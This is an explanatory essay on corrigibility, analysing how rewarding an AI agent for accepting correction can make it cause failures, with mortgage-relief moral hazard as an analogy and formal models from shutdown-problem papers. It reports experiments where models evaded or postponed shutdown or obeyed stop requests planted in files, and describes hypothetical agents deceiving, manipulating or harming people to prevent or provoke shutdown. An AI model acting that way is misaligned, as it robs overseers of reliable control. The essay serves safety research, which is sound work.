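# When rewarding acceptance of correction creates an incentive to need correction

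## Correction, the events that trigger it, and what the agent gains

Corrigibility is an AI agent's disposition to tolerate or assist shutdown and modification by the people authorised to oversee it. A correction may involve switching the agent off, overriding a single action, or changing its goal or an answer it has given. In several proposals for making agents corrigible, the designer adds reward to the outcome in which the agent submits, so that it loses nothing by submitting. But if submitting brings more reward than carrying on, an agent that pursues reward gains by causing whatever leads people to correct it, and people mostly correct a machine because it has done something wrong.

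Lenders, insurers and relief agencies have faced a version of this problem for decades. A programme that helps only people who have failed in a specified way gives people a reason to fail in that way.

### Why an agent would resist shutdown

The standard model of a capable agent comes from decision theory. The agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. Reward plays a similar part in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Designers write a function that scores what happens, and training pushes the system towards behaviour that scores well. For either description to apply, the agent need only act as if it had wishes, as Thornley (2024) notes in *The shutdown problem*.

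A hypothetical agent has one task, worth 10 to it if finished and 0 if someone switches it off first. It estimates a 30 per cent chance of being switched off, so leaving the off switch alone has an expected utility of 7. Disabling the switch takes effort that lowers its utility by 1, but the agent is then certain to finish, for a total of 9, so it disables the switch. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if ..." The agent disables the switch because it can't complete the task while it is off, not because it fears death.

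Changes of goal work the same way. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced the term, points out that an agent will usually achieve more of its present goal if it keeps that goal. The agent therefore gains by stopping its programmers from replacing the goal, even after it works out that they intended the new one all along. Programmers will have reasons to replace goals. They may have specified the wrong one, training may have instilled something other than what they specified, or they may come to want something different, which is the third reason Hudson (2026) gives in *Corrigibility Transformation*.

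Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this argument proves less about real systems than its users suppose. An agent with several goals, including respect for human preferences, might lose more by resisting than it gains. The experimental results are also mixed. In the experiment Thorstad examines most closely, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, the models o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got round an announced shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. When researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. In a more recent test, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, sent 63,000 stop requests to seven models in the middle of recorded programming work, and gave the models a way to check that the request came from a trusted operator. The models failed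 to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the setting. The highest overall rate for one model in one setting was 11.7 per cent, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2. In recorded sessions with real developers, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2 per cent of the plainest requests, which simply told it to stop.

Current models mostly stop when told to. The argument for rewarding agents that accept correction and the argument that such rewards backfire both depend on the same assumption about how an agent would behave if it pursued a goal more consistently than current models do.

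### Why designers thought of payment

The obvious alternative is to program the agent to obey. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyzes a small game in which the designers do this, and the agent avoids the states in which anyone can give it the order. Penalties for tampering have a related weakness. Soares and colleagues argue that an agent that still benefits from keeping its programmers away from the button has reason to look for a method that the penalty's wording doesn't cover.

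A more appealing idea is to leave the agent unsure of its own goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that treats a person's reach for the switch as evidence about what that person values. Such a robot has an incentive to keep the switch working and none to switch itself off. But Carey shows that this result depends on the programmers setting up the uncertainty correctly. If the reward function contains a sign error, the robot can ignore the person, even though the switch is meant for catching such errors.

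Adding a reward for accepting correction requires less of the programmers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, stress that designers can make this adjustment without understanding everything else the agent's reward implies, and that the method should still work for agents more capable than their controllers. In the invented example, a reward of 10 on shutdown makes leaving the switch alone worth 10 and disabling it worth 9, so the agent stops resisting.

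Suppose the designers pay 15 instead, as a safety margin. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 11.5 to the agent. Spending 1 unit of effort to make its shutdown certain is worth 14, so the agent does that if it can. The larger payment has changed the payoff gap, which is the agent's value if corrected, payments included, minus its value if it carries on. The gap was −10 without payment and 0 with a payment of 10, and it is now +5.

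Hudson illustrates the same problem on a grid. An agent heads for a target tile, and one tile on the way may issue a shutdown request. A button off the path disables these requests. By default, the agent walks straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designers forbid refusal, it first makes a detour to press the button. If they reward acceptance, it loops back over the tile to trigger requests that would not otherwise have occurred.

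### The five desiderata, and the third in particular

Soares and colleagues reduced the problem to three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written down a goal that they do not entirely trust, and they must fold it into a utility function that meets five desiderata:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
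2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get it pressed by other means.
4. It has an incentive to build further agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects it pursues the goal that the programmers wrote down.

In 2015, the four researchers knew of no design that met all five. Hudson's construction meets the first three and the fifth, and an extension addresses the fourth.

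An agent that is too willing to switch itself off can be useless or dangerous. In another of Carey's games, the designers attach a large reward to shutdown, and the agent shuts down even when its goal is sound, so its owners get nothing from it. The greater danger arises when the agent cannot reach the button and has to get people to press it, which they do when they see it misbehave. Soares and colleagues prove that, in their model, a large enough reward for shutdown can make manipulation worthwhile, so the agent may deliberately cause harm to get somebody to stop it.

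The third desideratum restricts the agent's incentives, which is more demanding than restricting its conduct. An agent that would gain from shutdown violates it even if every route to the button is blocked. Soares and colleagues compare blocking those routes to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, so that it counteracts the heating coil. They consider it a mistake to build a system that searches for ways to harm its programmers, even if everyone expects the search to fail.

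Thorstad drops this desideratum, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) go further in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. They defend building AIs that seek shutdown, and argue that such systems need not manipulate people to get it. Thorstad is surely right about honest disclosure. An agent that tells its operators about a fault it has found in itself makes them more likely to press the button, and nobody should want to train that behavior out. Soares and colleagues themselves remark that not every action that makes a press more likely is manipulative.

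*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) has a narrower condition, which rules out causing shutdown only when shutdown is not called for, so it permits what the honest agent does. But it leaves a gap when applied over time. If an agent first does damage that makes shutdown the right response, the condition no longer forbids it from causing shutdown. The 2015 wording includes "otherwise cause", so it also covers the earlier damage.

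### Relief for borrowers who have missed payments

In 2024 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) opened the Veterans Affairs Servicing Purchase programme (VASP) for veterans about to lose their homes. The VA bought the mortgage from the servicer, the company that collects the payments, and the veteran kept paying at an interest rate of 2.5 per cent. To qualify, a loan had to be between 3 and 60 months delinquent, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2024). More than 33,000 veterans received VASP loans before the Trump administration ended the programme, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's VA killed a home loan program* (2026).

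A trigger is the event that leads an overseer or a programme to act, such as a pressed button or a run of missed payments. Missed payments are also a qualifying failure, which is a trigger in which the recipient does badly and gains a benefit as a result. Lenders have a sensible reason to use such rules, because they cannot easily tell who will default without help, as Mayer, Morrison and colleagues (2011) explain in *Mortgage Modification and Strategic Behavior*. Most people who owe more than their homes are worth keep paying anyway, and helping them all would cost a great deal, so lenders use missed payments as quick evidence of need.

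A borrower's gain from VASP depended on their existing loan. For a 30-year loan of $300,000, the monthly payment, excluding arrears, taxes and insurance, is about $1,996 at 7 per cent and $1,185 at 2.5 per cent, a saving of about $810. A veteran who had borrowed at 3 per cent would have saved about $80 a month. Recent borrowers therefore had a strong incentive to fall behind, while those who had bought when rates were low had almost none.

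Representative Derrick Van Orden told a congressional subcommittee, in a statement posted on Vote Smart, that VASP posed "a real moral hazard". Moral hazard occurs when people change their behaviour because someone else bears the cost of a bad outcome. For example, a driver with full insurance may park less carefully. According to Stars and Stripes (2025), Van Orden feared that veterans would intentionally fall behind to get the lower rate.

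People do not always act on an incentive. Lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center (2025) wrote that there had been no evidence of veterans defaulting just to get the 2.5 per cent loan. Doing so would also have been risky, because the VA told borrowers that they could not apply for VASP themselves and that the servicer would decide, after ruling out repayment plans and other remedies. Borrowers did respond to an offer of relief from the mortgage company Countrywide. Mayer, Morrison and colleagues (2014) estimated, in the published version of their study, that monthly delinquency rose ten per cent after the company announced relief for delinquent borrowers.

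### Three responses to the incentive

When a failure brings a benefit, the person or system that receives the benefit may cause the failure. A borrower with money in the bank might stop paying to qualify for a hardship programme, and an AI agent rewarded for accepting correction might break something so that its operators step in. The borrower has still caused the qualifying failure even though there is no real hardship, because the programme acts on the missed payment.

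Taking less care is harder to detect than deliberately causing the event that triggers relief or correction. A borrower who knows that relief exists may save less for a bad month, and a programming agent may skip a test that would have caught a bug. Failures become more frequent, but any one of them could have been bad luck, so the effect shows only in failure rates across many cases.

The recipient can also report a failure that never happened, as when a borrower invents a lost job on a hardship form. Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example of false certification, although the reward in it is for sales rather than for accepting correction. A robot at a concert hands out wristbands to adults and later serves drinks, earning 1 point for each drink sold to someone with a band. Staff check one attendee in a hundred, and the robot loses a point for each wrong band they find. People look their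 true age group two times in three. For an attendee who looks under eighteen, withholding the band is worth 0 on average and handing it over is worth about 0.99. The robot therefore gives everybody a band, so the record that determines its reward describes every customer as an adult, whatever their actual age.

All three responses differ from resisting correction, where the agent gains by carrying on and the payoff gap is negative. Kimi K3, one of the models that Biyani and colleagues tested, confirmed that a shutdown request was authentic and then postponed the shutdown because its finished work was still "unsubmitted". An agent that caused a failure in order to be rewarded for accepting correction would be doing the opposite, because it would be seeking correction.

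Accepting mistaken or unauthorised corrections is a separate fault. Biyani and colleagues planted 32 stop requests per model in files and query results that the agents read while working. The agents could not check where a request came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them and Qwen for none. On genuine requests under similar conditions, Gemini failed to comply 4 per cent of the time and Qwen 47.5 per cent. Gemini did nothing to bring about the planted requests and received no reward for obeying them, so its result is not evidence that it would cause a failure. Rewarding stops could still make this fault worse, since an agent rewarded for every stop has little reason to question whether the request is genuine.

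### How far findings carry over

A relief programme has the same incentive structure as a shutdown button that rewards the agent when pressed. In both, someone responds to an event, the party that benefits from the response can influence the event, and the benefit may exceed what that party gives up. A finding about one may not hold for the other, so applying it requires a separate argument each time.

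Mayer and colleagues list three things that may limit strategic default: borrowers who default pay more for credit afterwards, some borrowers think default is wrong, and others never calculate whether they would gain from it. An AI agent has no credit record, and any scruples it has depend on its training. But homeowners could read about the Countrywide settlement in the news, while an AI system must either learn from its rewards that failure is beneficial or infer this from what it has read.

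Theoretical results apply to AI systems more readily than findings about people do, provided the system behaves like the agent in the model. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) applies principal-agent economics, the study of how one party gets another to act on its behalf, to long-lived AI assistants. It notes that whatever makes continued operation valuable to an agent also gives it something to lose from termination. That follows from the pay-offs alone, whereas the ten per cent rise at Countrywide depended on who the borrowers were, what else they owed and what they thought would happen if they stopped paying.

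## When an agent gains by causing its own correction

Whether an agent gains by bringing about its own correction depends on four quantities. Two of them make up the payoff gap: C, the agent's value if corrected, and V, its value if it carries on. Some act, such as deleting a file it needs, raises the probability of correction by Δp and costs the agent c in effort or spoiled work. If the probability would otherwise be p, an agent that leaves the file alone can expect

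pC + (1 − p)V,

and an agent that deletes it can expect

(p + Δp)C + (1 − p − Δp)V − c.

Subtracting the first expression from the second cancels every term containing p. The agent gains from the act when

Δp(C − V) > c.

In words, the payoff gap multiplied by the extra chance of collecting it has to exceed the cost of the act.

Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and correction is worth 12. Deleting the file directly lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5 but raises the probability of correction by 0.5. The higher probability adds 0.5 × (12 − 10) = 1 to the expected payoff, so the agent gains 0.5 overall. If the designers lower the reward for accepting correction so that correction is worth 10.5, the higher probability adds only 0.25, which is less than the 0.5 lost by deleting the file, so the agent leaves the file alone. The agent breaks even when C, the value of correction, is 11.

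A small overpayment is therefore harmless as long as the agent's cost of causing a correction is high enough. But the designers set only the payment, not this cost. A more capable agent may find a way to get itself corrected at a lower cost, and once that cost falls below 0.25, a C of 10.5 is too high.

### Five premises, and what can be said against each

For the inequality to give an agent a reason to fail, five things have to be true:

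1. Correction pays the agent more than carrying on.
2. The payment depends on a correction actually happening.
3. The agent can influence the trigger.
4. Whoever pays does not separate the failures that the agent caused from other failures.
5. The agent anticipates the payment.

Each remedy works by making one of these false, so a good objection to a premise is usually also a suggestion for a remedy.

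An agent has a reason to cause its own correction if being corrected earns it more reward than carrying on. Most researchers in the field worry about the opposite case, in which an agent resists correction. Biyani and colleagues cite ten recent experimental papers on shutdown resistance and related failures of oversight, and an agent that resists shutdown will not break anything in order to be stopped. Designers also don't always have to reward an agent for accepting correction. The robot in *The Off-Switch Game*, for example, accepts shutdown without any such reward.

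Both points are sound for agents that get no reward for accepting correction. Such a reward can become too large without anyone changing it. Soares and colleagues note that an agent's expectations for its ordinary goal may vary wildly while it runs. An agent might at first expect a value of 10 whether it is shut down or carries on, and then see a project fail, which cuts the value of carrying on to 7. The gap in favor of shutdown is now +3, so the agent has a reason to get itself shut down to escape the loss. Exact compensation is meant to hold the gap at zero, and partial compensation keeps it negative.

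Designers could reward an agent's readiness to accept correction, whether or not a correction comes, and the agent would then gain nothing extra by causing one. Rewarding the correction itself is easier in training, however, because an overseer can see whether an agent stopped but can only predict whether it would have stopped. Goldstein and Robinson, for example, suggest putting a shutdown button in the training environment and giving the agent a large reward every time it presses the button.

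Designers can limit an agent's influence over the trigger by locking the button away and letting the agent only answer questions, but removing that influence entirely would make the button useless as a safeguard. *Human Control* (2023) defines a shutdown problem as a causal chain: the AI's first decision affects whether a person asks it to shut down, the request affects its second decision, which is whether to obey, and that decision determines whether it shuts down and how well the person fares. Removing the agent's influence would cut the first link. People press the button because of how the agent has behaved, so if its behaviour had no effect on them, they would be shutting it down at random. Designers can still choose triggers that are hard for the agent to bring about, much as a relief agency can pay for hurricane damage with less worry than for missed payments, because recipients can't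 cause a hurricane.

An operator might also read through the agent's commands, find that the agent deleted the file itself, and withhold the reward. In the 2015 model of Soares and colleagues, however, once someone has pressed the button, the agent gets the same reward for shutting down whatever it did beforehand. Designers could make the reward depend on whether the agent caused the problem, although this would catch sabotage more easily than carelessness. It would not work at all against an agent that values shutdown itself, because people have to stop a machine that is doing damage, whatever its reasons.

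Many systems in use do not meet the last premise, anticipation. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which almost certainly does not know that people can turn it off. Such a program cannot plan to be corrected, but it might still learn to cause correction, because training can strengthen whatever behaviour came before a reward even if the system forecasts nothing. Experiments on small simulated grids can test for this. For agents that do plan, a short horizon would help. Thornley proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to prevent or cause a later press of the button. The drawback is that an agent too impatient to arrange a failure for a reward next week would not do useful work for that reward either.

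Thornley's First Theorem addresses whether an agent that would gain from a press would try to cause one, a question that remains even if all five premises hold. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and its choice changes only the probability of the press. If it prefers what it expects after a press to what it expects otherwise, then under the theorem's conditions it will reliably try to cause the press. The theorem covers a wider class of agents than the expected-utility maximisers that Soares and colleagues studied.

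One of those conditions is that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about having tampered with it. Thorstad rejects this condition and gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat the thing, but once told to drop it, it would rather obey. An AI that cared about human preferences might likewise mind having manipulated anyone, and that aversion would be part of c in the inequality. Thornley doubts that developers could reliably train such an aversion. Thorstad answers that it would need special training only if the agent were otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop.

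That answer is fair for catastrophes, which are Thorstad's subject. It is less reassuring about a programming agent that breaks a build to collect a reward for accepting the fix, because an agent could respect human preferences well enough never to endanger anyone and still break a build for the reward.

### A shutdown reward that is too low or too high

Soares and colleagues prove that rewarding an agent for shutting down can give it an incentive either to cause the shutdown button to be pressed or to prevent it. They combine two utility functions. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets utility from its ordinary goal. If somebody does, it gets a high constant for shutting down and a lower one for anything else. An agent with only the shutdown function would behave the same way whatever the two constants were, as long as the first was higher. In the combined function, the size of the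 high constant matters a great deal, because the agent compares it with the utility available from its ordinary goal.

Theorem 1 concerns an act, such as deceiving the programmers, that sets back the agent's ordinary goal but makes a press of the shutdown button less likely. The agent prefers this act to its default if the shutdown reward is below some threshold. Theorem 2 concerns an act that also sets back the ordinary goal but makes a press more likely. The agent prefers this act to its default if the shutdown reward is above some threshold.

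The thresholds follow from a few lines of algebra. Let v be the value of the default action if nobody presses, χ the setback to the ordinary goal, p the default chance of a press and δ the change that the act makes to it. The agent prefers to cause a press when the shutdown reward exceeds

v + χ(1 − p − δ)/δ,

and prefers to prevent one when the reward is below

v − χ(1 − p + δ)/δ.

If v = 10, χ = 0.5 and the default chance of correction is 30 per cent, an act that raises the chance to 80 per cent is worthwhile once the reward exceeds 10.2, and an act that lowers it to zero is worthwhile once the reward falls below about 8.3. Between those values the agent does neither. Soares and colleagues likewise argue, without numbers, that a rough match may be enough while manipulation is costly, but that the match has to get closer as the cost falls.

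The upper threshold is lower than the 11 in the earlier example, although the loss from the act is again 0.5 and the act again raises the chance of correction by 50 percentage points. This is because the agent in the 2015 model bears the loss only if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives the full shutdown reward, however badly it has damaged its own work. When an act is certain to alarm people into pressing the button, the agent therefore expects no loss from it, and gains if the shutdown reward is even slightly too high.

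Soares and colleagues use Theorem 2 to warn that an agent might deliberately cause harm to get the button pressed. The theorem shows only that an agent can gain overall from an act that raises the chance of a press, even when the act otherwise leaves it worse off. It doesn't establish whether the act with the smallest downside for the agent would be dangerous or merely a nuisance.

Choosing the payment well may not be enough if the agent can alter its own rewards. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that can switch themselves off for a reward of zero, or can permanently rewrite their reward to a constant more than twice the best they could otherwise earn. It proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of the 2015 desiderata across the class of problems containing such options. An agent that can rewrite its reward controls the value of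 continuing to operate, so the designers cannot set a payment to match it. The paper avoids this result by using several reward signals in strict order of priority, with safety ranked above the task.

### A simulated car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates a longer example, in which an agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars, ten electric cars, or nine petrol cars while using the spare capacity for lobbying. The local people are slowly turning against petrol cars. If the agent does not interfere, they press a button at the end of the sixth step to stop petrol production. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 before the press and loses it 2 afterwards. In the basic version, an electric car earns 1 at any time.

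Lobbying moves the button press earlier or later, and Holtman calls how far each lobbying step moves it the agent's lobbying power. The basic version shows the premise about influence in its simplest form. An agent with zero lobbying power never lobbies, and an agent with any of the positive values Holtman tried lobbies for delay.

Holtman then fixed the lobbying power at 0.6 and varied what an electric car earns after the press. At 1.0 the agent lobbies for a later press. At 2.0 it does not lobby, and builds petrol cars until the people stop it. At 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5 it lobbies for an earlier press.

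The gain condition explains why the lobbying changes direction. A step of petrol production earns 20. If electric cars earn 2.5 each after the press, a step of electric production earns 25, so bringing the press forward by one step is worth 5. This takes two rounds of lobbying, which reduce production by two petrol cars, worth 4. (These sums ignore the discount that the agent applies to later rewards.) If electric cars earn 1.0 each, a step of electric production earns 10, so each step of delay is worth 10. If they earn 2.0 each, both kinds of production earn 20 per step and the agent gains nothing by lobbying.

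Holtman's agent finds the best plan by running a copy of the simulated world rather than by learning, so it anticipates the payment perfectly. The runs therefore confirm the algebra in a setting with many steps, but they don't show how often a trained system would discover the same plan. They also reveal a practical difficulty, which is that the designers must build in the figure of 2.0 before the agent starts. If people wait until the press to decide what electric cars will earn, the agent can lobby them about that figure too. Holtman follows Stuart Armstrong's earlier insight that the agent can be programmed to calculate the balancing payment itself at the moment of the press.

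### Is it bad for an AI to seek shutdown?

Goldstein and Robinson propose deliberately making shutdown worth more to an AI than continuing to run. The AI's only final goal would be to be shut down, and its surroundings would prevent it from shutting itself down. In one example, the shutdown button sits in a safe with a cryptographic lock, and the operators offer the AI access in exchange for completed tasks. If the AI learns to hack, it opens the safe and presses the button, so the operators lose a worker instead of facing a hostile hacker.

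They see three advantages. The first is that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. A designer could define shutdown as using less than a certain amount of computing power and reward it in training without much difficulty.

The second concerns goals that an AI can never be sure it has met. An AI that wants at least a thousand paperclips will always give some small probability to having miscounted. It therefore has a reason to make more and keep checking, and it eventually competes with people for resources, whereas an AI that has shut down can do none of these things.

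The third advantage is that the goal works as a tripwire. If a dangerous capability also lets an AI reach the shutdown button, an AI that acquires the capability shuts itself down, and its operators learn what it had become able to do.

Soares and colleagues objected that such an AI has a reason to manipulate people when they control the shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson concede that it might behave "in the most annoying or dangerous ways possible" to get itself turned off. They treat this as two complaints, that the manipulation might hurt people, making the AI unsafe, and that people might keep shutting it down, making it useless.

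Threats are a particular problem when an AI wants to be shut down. An AI that threatens people to get money for a factory risks being switched off and losing the factory. An AI that wants shutdown doesn't face this risk, because the natural defence against its threat is to switch it off, which is what it demanded. People could limit the damage by adopting a policy of always complying at once, but the AI would then do no work, since making a credible threat is quicker than doing a month of tasks.

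Goldstein and Robinson reply that shutdown lets developers fail safely and try again. Suppose an AI built to draw cute animals starts drawing disturbing ones so that somebody will turn it off. Its developers shut it down and change the next version so that this tactic works less well than doing the job. They might use a slow shutdown, in which they cut the AI's computing power until it is nearly off and can no longer manipulate anyone or speed up the process. A misbehaving AI would then wait longer to reach its goal than an obedient one. They say a decisive objection would have to show that no environment of this kind can work, and they doubt that anyone could easily show this.

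Goldstein and Robinson also suggest keeping shutdown-seeking AIs in the laboratory. Developers would use them to test a development process, then use the same process to build AIs with other goals for the public. Users would never interact with an AI that wanted them to turn it off. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the AIs in public use would then have no tripwire.

The slow shutdown is the best of these replies, because it lowers the reward for misbehaviour specifically. It needs operators who can tell misbehaviour from honest failure, which is the fourth premise. The argument from trying again is weaker. It works for unpleasant pictures, but a first attempt at alarming people could do damage that a second version could not repair. In their footnotes, Goldstein and Robinson mention an AI that destroys itself along with much of the population, and one that regards all its copies as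 itself and tries to destroy the world to be rid of them. They also consider an AI that disempowers humanity before trying to shut down, in case a failed attempt turns out to be its last. They think this AI would do better to try shutting down directly, since people might block an AI that was seizing power.

Goldstein and Robinson's design also gives up part of corrigibility. A shutdown-seeking AI accepts being turned off, but it may resist people who try to remove its goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. They accept this and argue that an AI can be safe without being corrigible. They also grant that utility indifference would avoid manipulation, but think its exact weighting would be much harder to train.

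Other published responses question how useful such an AI could be. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that seeks its own shutdown as fairly safe but not very useful, since it will shut down instead of doing its tasks. Carey's game with a large shutdown reward led to the same behavior. The locked safe is meant to prevent this, so the objection holds only if the safe is too easy to open.

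*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a failure in which training teaches an agent to value the steps that lead towards shutdown as well as shutdown itself. The agent may then stay on indefinitely to keep collecting reward for the steps, behaving much like an agent that resists shutdown even though its designers wanted it to accept shutdown.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) gives the fullest response. It develops the idea using two sandboxes, or sealed computing environments, one inside the other. The inner sandbox is weak enough that an AI with any worrying ability could escape it. A simple, fast shutdown button sits just outside, and the outer sandbox, which is as strong as the developers can make it, surrounds both. The AI's first goal is to shut itself down by pressing the button. If it can't, its second goal is to be helpful.

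Conitzer proposes countering manipulation by giving the AI an easier way out. The developers could set up a public website that opens the inner sandbox as soon as anyone visits, and tell the AI the address. An AI that could talk people into something dangerous could surely talk one of them into visiting a website. Under the gain condition, the agent gives up less by doing this than by doing anything harmful, so it chooses the harmless act.

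This works only if the harmless route is easier than causing harm, but getting something wrong takes very little skill. An AI that cannot persuade anybody or solve any of the puzzles guarding the harmless route might still be able to wipe a database, and its operators would turn it off for that too. Conitzer would also tell the AI to shut down quickly and gracefully, and to prefer the button to other methods. That should help, but Conitzer admits that such instructions are hard to specify precisely, and shutdown was chosen as the goal partly because it is simple.

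Seeking shutdown is not bad in itself. If an AI can press the button without help, people usually lose only the use of the machine. Seeking shutdown becomes dangerous when people control the button and press it mainly in response to harm, as they normally do, because the AI then has a reason to cause harm.

Conitzer also worries that an AI might launch other AIs before it shuts down, to make sure that it stays off. It might delay shutting down and rearrange the world to suit its plan in the meantime. It might also work well for years, until people depend on it, and then find a way to shut itself down. Conitzer recommends addressing that last case with puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves.

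Conitzer also sets out what a proof of safety would need. For every dangerous set of capabilities, there must be a lesser set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must build and test an AI with capabilities between the two before they build anything stronger. That AI must choose to escape and press the button at once, and the developers must then stop making stronger ones. Under these assumptions, nobody ever builds the dangerous AI, because an earlier one will have shut itself down and development will have ended. Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong. The last depends on how developers respond, and a company whose AI keeps shutting itself down has a reason to make the button harder to reach.

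## Paying exactly what correction costs the agent

Exact compensation keeps the payoff gap at zero, so it should leave the agent with no reason to avoid or seek correction. AI researchers call this utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. The value of carrying on changes as the agent works, so the compensation tracks the agent's own estimate of that value.

### How the correcting term works

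Soares and colleagues build the method into their three-step model of an agent with a shutdown button. The agent's ordinary goal is U_N, and U_S is a utility function that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets U_N. If somebody does, it gets U_S plus a correcting term f, which depends on its first action, a₁:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

Here E means expected value, and the vertical bar means "given that". The bonus, left of the minus sign, gives the agent what it would expect to earn if nobody pressed the button, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. The penalty, on the right, takes away what the agent expects to earn by shutting down, so the agent has no reason to cause a press.

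Suppose the agent expects a reward of 10 from its ordinary goal and 3 from shutting down. The correcting term is 7, so pressing the shutdown button leaves the agent with 3 + 7 = 10. If the designers carelessly set the reward for shutting down at 12, the correcting term becomes −2 and the agent still gets 10. So the designers no longer have to guess the right size of the shutdown reward. If the agent acts over many steps, though, they need a correcting term for every possible history before the button press.

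The term f does not interfere with shutdown. When somebody presses the button, the agent has already taken its first action, so f is a constant that raises the value of every remaining option equally. The agent therefore chooses as if U_S were its only goal, which is Theorem 3 of the 2015 paper.

Theorem 4 concerns the agent's choice before the press. If somebody presses the button, the agent's expected utility is

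E[U_S | pressed; a₁] + E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁],

which reduces to E[U_N | not pressed; a₁]. That is also its expected utility if nobody presses the button, so the probability of a press drops out. The agent ranks its first actions by this one figure and will not accept a lower figure to make a press more or less likely. Deceiving the programmers at a cost of 0.5 to its ordinary goal now simply loses it 0.5.

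According to Theorem 5, before anyone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly as if it had only its ordinary goal and believed nobody would press it. This can be wasteful. In Holtman's car factory, an agent with a similar correcting term gives up a step of production to double its future output of petrol cars. It does this even in the sixth step, just before people stop petrol production, so it never uses that improvement. Thorstad argues more generally that proposed solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance.

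### The coin and the arm

The condition "not pressed" causes trouble when the agent can influence which events lead to a press. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent's ordinary goal gives it 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch the coin or build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, an unpressed button reveals nothing about the coin. Heads still has a probability of 0.5, and the expected value is

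0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Given an unpressed button, heads is certain, and the expected value is

1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

The agent builds the arm. It would do so at any cost to its ordinary goal below 5.

The correcting term supplies the extra 5. When the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent gets 10, whereas without the arm it would get 0. It gets 10 because that is the average value of continuing in the cases where the button is not pressed, and the arm removes the bad cases from that average.

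A farmer could exploit a subsidy in the same way if it paid the average yield of the planted fields for every field left unplanted. Suppose five fields yield 10 each and five yield nothing. The farmer gets 50 by planting all ten, but 100 by planting only the five good ones, because the subsidy pays 10 for each barren field.

Theorem 4 still holds. It shows that the agent won't accept a loss merely to change how likely a press is, but the arm changes the circumstances in which a press occurs.

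The same reasoning leads the agent to accept very bad gambles. Suppose a gamble yields 1,000 with a probability of one in a million, and an arm presses the button after every loss. The agent values this gamble at 1,000, so it would choose it over a guaranteed 999 and almost certainly be shut down.

The agent also has a reason to dismantle anything that presses the button after good news. If the arm pressed the button on heads instead, an unpressed button would mean tails, so the agent would remove the arm. Likewise, if the agent realises that its programmers would shut it down after an event that its goal counts as very good, it has an incentive to change how they would react. Those may be exactly the occasions when the programmers need the button, because they do not entirely trust that goal.

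### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how well things are likely to go given that the agent takes it, whether or not the action causes the outcome. The philosopher David Lewis criticised the theory in 1981 for promoting "an irrational policy of managing the news". Building the arm ensures that an unpressed button is good news about the coin without changing how the coin lands.

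The people Lewis had in mind only arrange to receive good news and are no better off, but this agent really does get 10 on tails. It is making the right choice given the utility function its designers wrote, so better reasoning by the agent would not solve the problem, and the designers have to change the reward for accepting correction.

An agent that cannot reach the button can still get people to press it after a disappointing result, by committing in advance to do something destructive whenever it gets one. For example, before a trading agent knows whether it will lose money, it might set up a program that wipes its records after any losing day. The loss would be ordinary bad luck, but wiping the records would be a qualifying failure.

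The gain depends on when the designers calculate the correcting term. In the coin example, the term reflects what the agent expected before the coin landed. If they recalculate it after tails but before the press, carrying on is worth 0, and the term brings the value of correction down to 0 as well. The agent then gains nothing from either an arm or a threat of damage.

Holtman's correcting term works this way, because the agent calculates both parts from the state of the world at the moment of the press. Holtman tested it on a version of the coin example in which a gamble either doubles one step's production to 20 cars or reduces it to none. The gamble comes with a free arm that presses the button after a loss. With a correcting term based on the 2015 formula, the agent gambled at every probability of winning that Holtman tried, from 30 to 70 per cent. With Holtman's term, it refused at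 30 and 40 per cent, had no preference at 50, and gambled at 60 and 70. These choices would produce the most cars on average.

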